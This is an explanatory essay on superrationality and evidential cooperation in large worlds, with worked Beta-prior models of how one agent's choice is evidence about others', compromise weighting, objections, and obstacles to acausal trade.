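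In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter gave the name *superrationality* to cooperation between players who expect one another to reason alike. Oesterheld adapts one of Hofstadter's games in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Twenty players each receive the same letter and reply once, without communicating. Each can either cooperate, which gives each of the other 19 players $2, or defect, which gives the player herself $5. A player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, but each player gets 19 × 2 = $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

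Let δ be the probability that another player cooperates if the agent cooperates, minus the same probability if she defects. Under EDT she cooperates when 38δ > 5, so δ must exceed about 0.13. With 1,000 players, δ would only have to exceed 0.0025. With two players, no correlation would be strong enough, because $2 is less than $5.

Superrational players can share a policy and still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's games, a billion dollars goes to a player who asks for it, but only if none of the other 19 asks. If all twenty act alike, nobody wins. The online entry *Acausal Trade* gives a solution in which each player asks with probability 1/20, so the probability that somebody wins is about 0.38.

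### One unknown rate of cooperation

A simple factor graph shows where a value of δ could come from. It is a construction from textbook probability, not a published model of acausal choice. Each agent i makes a choice aᵢ, which is 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. A single variable θ, the unknown rate of cooperation, connects to every choice through a factor worth θ for cooperating and 1 − θ for defecting. One more factor expresses what the agent believes about θ beforehand:

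p(θ) ∝ θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

This is a Beta(α, β) distribution. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means the agent holds her estimate more firmly. She reasons as though she had already watched α agents cooperate and β agents defect.

Suppose she now observes n real agents, of whom k cooperate. Her estimate of the rate becomes (α + k)/(α + β + n). Her own act counts as one more observation, so her estimate for each agent she has not observed is

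if she cooperates: (α + k + 1)/(α + β + n + 1)

if she defects: (α + k)/(α + β + n + 1)

Subtracting gives

δ = 1/(α + β + n + 1)

The number of cooperators, k, cancels. Her act is equally strong evidence whether most agents cooperate or most defect.

If there are M unobserved agents, each cooperator is worth b to her, and cooperating costs her c, the expected gain from cooperating is M × b × δ − c. Take α + β = 9, M = 10,000, b = 0.2 and c = 1:

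| Agents observed | δ | Expected benefit | After the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 200 | 199 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 20 | 19 |
| 990 | 0.001 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,990 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |

Neal's embezzlers face the same calculation with only one other agent. Oesterheld titles a section on this effect "Lack of knowledge is evidential power". He thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

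Learning more can therefore leave every agent worse off. Suppose that all 10,001 agents first study the records of 2,000 others. The expected benefit of cooperating falls to 2,000/2,010, slightly less than the cost, so they all defect and get nothing. If they had all cooperated without studying the records, each would have gained 1,999. An agent who settles on a policy before she sees the records avoids this loss.

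### What the model assumes

The agents in this graph are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them changes no probability. The deciding agent must therefore regard herself as one more draw from the same population. This assumption is doubtful if she cooperates because she has been thinking about correlated choices, since most agents have never considered them. Her choice is evidence mainly about other agents who reason this way, so M should count only those agents.

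The model also assumes that the tickle defence does not apply, so that her own reasons do not screen off her act from θ. But the defence can apply in part. Suppose that her choice reflects the common rate with probability s and otherwise comes from private reasons, which on average lead to cooperation just as often. If she cannot tell which happened, δ is multiplied by s. With no observations and s = 0.01, the expected benefit drops from 200 to 2. Below s = 0.005, she should defect.

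A CDT agent still defects, because θ plays the same role here as the lesion in the smoking problem.

### Cooperation in a large world

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) applies this reasoning to the whole universe. Oesterheld argues that the universe is probably vast, or one of many, and contains agents who think about such problems much as we do. We cannot affect most of them, but our actions could serve the goals of some, and some could serve ours. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, the idea was formerly called multiverse-wide superrationality and is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

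In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 to her and to everyone who shares her goal, or build a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value art and discovery. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art and suffering, and could easily relieve the suffering. If the two agents reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

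There is a cost that this story leaves out. Cooperating is also evidence that agents who share her goal will cooperate, and each of them then gives up 1 that she would have valued. Let N₁ be the number of other agents with her goal and N₂ the number with the other goal, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the shifts in their probabilities of cooperating. She should cooperate under EDT when

100 × N₂ × δ₂ > 1 + N₁ × δ₁

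When the numbers are huge, the 1 on the right, her own sacrifice, hardly matters. Dividing both shifts by a thousand then leaves the advice unchanged, because it depends on their ratio. If the two groups are equally large, she should cooperate unless her choice is more than 100 times stronger evidence about her own kind than about the others.

Treutlein derives a similar condition for any number of goals, with each group weighted by how likely the agent thinks another agent is to belong to it. He also considers adding agents whose choices are independent of hers, which in a large enough world has the same effect as giving less weight to their groups. An agent may reasonably suspect that those who share her values are also the most likely to share her way of deciding. This suspicion reduces the gains from cooperating.

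Acausal trade usually relies on mutual prediction instead of similarity. *Acausal Trade* describes one agent that values time and another that values space. If the first is somewhere with plenty of space but little time, it can do little for itself and a great deal for the second. It helps the second if it predicts that the second would do the same in the opposite situation. Treutlein thinks that humans might manage ECL, while trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. But he sees no principled distinction between the two, because an agent who relies on similarity must still work out what a merely similar agent would do in a merely similar situation.

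### What counts as cooperating

Everyone in the Beta model has the same two options, unlike the agents in Oesterheld's example. There, the suffering reducer cooperates by promoting art and defects by relieving suffering, while the art lover does the reverse, so their acts differ whether both cooperate or both defect. A coupling that favoured matching acts would pair one agent's cooperation with the other's defection, and reasoning from it would lead each agent to the wrong choice. The coupling has to join their policies ("serve the other's goal" or "serve your own"), and a further factor has to connect each policy to an act through the agent's goals and circumstances.

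Agents who both intend to cooperate must still decide how much to give. In an example that Treutlein derives from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Each agent who spends y units on Bob's goal produces √(2y) for him, with diminishing returns. If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

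They do better if each spends 2 units on Bob and the rest on Alice. Alice then gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4. Alice has given away a fifth of her resources and Bob three-fifths of his, but both have followed the same policy of maximising Alice's utility plus twice Bob's. Treutlein proves that agents must all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

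They must also choose the same weights without talking. Suppose Bob counts his own utility three times instead of twice. He keeps 4.5 units and gives Alice 0.5. If she still follows the original policy, she gets 8.5, which is less than she would have if she ignored him.

Oesterheld suggests putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise, and prefers the Nash bargaining solution as a rule that distant agents might independently find natural. Under that rule, each agent here would spend about 1.85 units on Bob. But the rule requires a default outcome to measure gains from, and agents who never negotiate have no obvious one. Treutlein also shows that some agents may do better by leaving the general compromise and forming a smaller one.

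Defenders of ECL reply that an agent can make a general commitment to benefit the values of everyone she is correlated with, and work out the details later. This commitment is natural enough for very different agents to think of it. It makes their situations more alike at the moment of choice, though they still have to agree eventually on how to weight the different values.

The agents Alice helps need not be the ones who help her. Suppose that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but not the reverse. Alice wants Bob to help the agents whose choices are evidence about his, since she is one of them. The matching policy for her is to help Charlie, because his choice is evidence about hers. A single factor graph cannot represent this circle, because within one joint distribution, if one choice is evidence about another,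 the reverse is also true. The asymmetry arises when agents know different things, for instance when Bob has already seen what Alice did, and each agent then needs a separate graph.

### Where the strength of a coupling comes from

Treutlein sets aside the question of what makes distant agents' decisions dependent and how anyone could tell. In the Beta model, α + β determines how strong the dependence is. Two people may both expect half of all agents to cooperate, one with a Beta(4.5, 4.5) prior and the other with a Beta(50,000, 50,000) prior. With the earlier payoffs, the expected benefit of cooperating is 200 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Observing a single agent cannot show who is right, because both people give that agent a one-half probability of cooperating. Comparing rates of cooperation across many populations could show it, but nobody has observed a distant population.

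A deeper problem would remain even with such data, because an agent performs only one of her possible acts. Suppose that A and B must decide together whether to take an act a, which costs them 1. They hope that a third agent C, whom they cannot contact, will take an act c, which is worth 5 to them. They disagree about the correlation:

| | Probability of c if they take a | Probability of c if they don't | Expected gain from a |
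|---|---|---|---|
| **A's view** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 |
| **B's view** | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If they take a, they may one day learn what C did, which would be evidence about the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, but there will never be direct evidence about 0.3 and 0.5. If C is a deterministic algorithm, there may be no fact about what it would have done had they chosen otherwise.

One writer on acausal trade concludes that evidential correlations are subjective, but allows a small chance that some objective standard exists. In this view, a reasoner who cannot compute an answer relies on rules of thumb that have worked on other questions. She applies the same rules to every act she considers, because she does not yet know which one she will perform. When she learns an answer, she corrects the rules and uses them for her next estimates, both for acts she takes and for acts she does not. A correlation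 is a by-product of these rules, so trusting it means trusting that the rules generalise.

The account draws on logical induction, a model of reasoning about mathematics in which many simple programs, called traders, bet on statements that nobody has yet proved. Traders that bet well gain influence over the probabilities. It suggests that A and B could settle their disagreement in one of these ways:

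- They could look for a different act whose effects they agree about, which avoids the question.
- They could average their probabilities, or compare the reasons and reference classes behind them.
- They could test their rules of thumb on mathematical questions unrelated to C, and give more weight to whichever rules predict better.

The writer favours testing and describes two versions. In the one that needs less computation, A and B train their traders separately, select the best from each side and combine their bets. But a trader may have a good record only because its rivals were poor. The version that needs more computation puts all the traders into one market from the start, with the average of the two priors and everything either side has observed.

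Testing can show that a rule is bad, but good rules can still disagree about the act not taken. Suppose that in every case A and B can check, agents like them took a and agents like C took c. "C does what we do" and "C always takes c" fit this record equally well, but taking a is worthwhile only if C does what they do. Learning too much is also a problem for the proposal. To discover a rule that gives sensible estimates for two possibilities, a reasoner may have to find out that one of them is false. If A and B worked out what C does, their own act would no longer be evidence about it.

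A reader asked how the proposal would handle near-identical twins who are unsure whether they are correlated. The author answered that each twin has a different probability to estimate, that of the other cooperating if she herself does. They could still share their rules of thumb, but they would not be disagreeing about a single number.

Another reader argued that agents create correlations, rather than estimate existing ones, by agreeing to follow the output of some further computation D, which acts as a contract. On a factor graph, constraints would then connect D's output to the acts of A and C. A could learn what C does without losing all influence, because D's output may still depend on how A would respond. This explains how a strong coupling could arise, but A still needs some reason to believe that C follows D. Her own decision to follow D is evidence about whether C does only if she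 and C are already correlated.

Treutlein raises the related difficulty that an agent cannot find out the conditional probabilities before choosing, because she and the other agent are trying to predict each other. How she commits to respond may affect what he does, so she is already making choices while she forms her beliefs. In a comment that Treutlein reports, Max Daniel connects this problem with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans, and thinks that writing on ECL underemphasizes it. The problem is serious for any graph with a fixed coupling, since the number on the factor depends partly on choices the agents have yet to make.

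### Objections to ECL

Some defenders of ECL offer a wager to people who accept CDT. Suppose that an agent gives EDT a 1% chance of being right. With the Beta model's figures and no observations, cooperating has an expected value of 0.01 × 199 − 0.99 × 1 = 1, so she should cooperate even though she is almost sure that CDT is right. The wager assumes that she can compare amounts of value across decision theories, and it weakens as δ falls. After 990 observations, she should cooperate only if she gives EDT a probability above 0.5.

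To critics this resembles Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money by promising an enormous reward with a tiny probability. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether the small chances are independent. Suppose an agent is making a choice, and each of 10,000 distant agents has a 0.001 chance of having an exact copy of her decision procedure. If these chances are independent, she can expect about ten copies, and the probability of none is less than 1 in 20,000. If instead either all of them are copies or none are, she still expects ten on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that her choice is evidence about nobody. Someone who doubts the whole idea of acausal influence is in this all-or-nothing case, so the objection holds for her.

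A different problem arises if the universe is infinite, which Treutlein thinks is the most likely way for it to be as large as ECL needs. If infinitely many correlated agents each produce a benefit, the total is infinite whether each benefit is 1 or 2, so ordinary sums treat the two outcomes as equally good. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and expects his conclusions to hold once this problem is solved. Every theory that adds up value across the universe faces the problem, but ECL is especially exposed because it depends on the universe being large.

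Oesterheld argues that the study of biological and cultural evolution offers at least weak evidence about what distant agents want. The agents must also care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we must be able to help them. He draws cautious practical advice from this, such as promoting ordinary cooperation and moral pluralism, and ensuring that later and wiser generations, including any superintelligent AI, reason well about the subject. He expects campaigning for one's own values to achieve less than it seems to, because doing so is evidence that agents with opposing values are campaigning too.

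### Practical obstacles to acausal trade

Armstrong's series of posts, also called *Acausal Trade*, starts with agents in separate rooms. Each agent exists with some probability, acts only in her own room, and can give up some of her utility to increase another agent's. Armstrong leaves out infinite worlds, bargaining over the gains, and deals that might bind agents from before they existed.

One of his findings is a "double decrease". If potential partners are less likely to exist, an agent expects less from them, so she also gives less, and so do they. A small example shows the size of the effect. Two agents with different goals have one unit of resources each, and investing x units in a goal produces √x. Each thinks that the other exists with probability p. If both give x to the other's goal, each expects √(1 − x) + p√x, which is highest when x = p²/(1 + p²):

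| Probability that the other exists | Share given to the other's goal | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

Dividing the probability by ten divides the gain by about eighty. Treutlein finds a similar pattern with square-root returns and a slower decline with logarithmic returns.

Armstrong concluded that most of the obstacles to trade are practical, though he had expected subtle theoretical ones. Agents may be so varied that nobody can guess which ones exist. Their goals, decision procedures or ideas of fairness may be incompatible, some may practise extortion, and designers may deliberately build agents that refuse to trade. He thinks a lot of trade might still happen if the number of potential partners is absurdly high, and that the number probably has to be that high because trading involves so much guesswork. An agent can only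 imagine her partners, so her biases affect whom she thinks she is trading with.

His conclusion follows more easily from his starting point than from the problem as a whole, because he assumes in his model that agents who would gain from a fair deal can rely on each other to keep it. Whether one agent's choice is evidence about another's, and how strong that evidence is, are theoretical questions that adding more partners does not answer.
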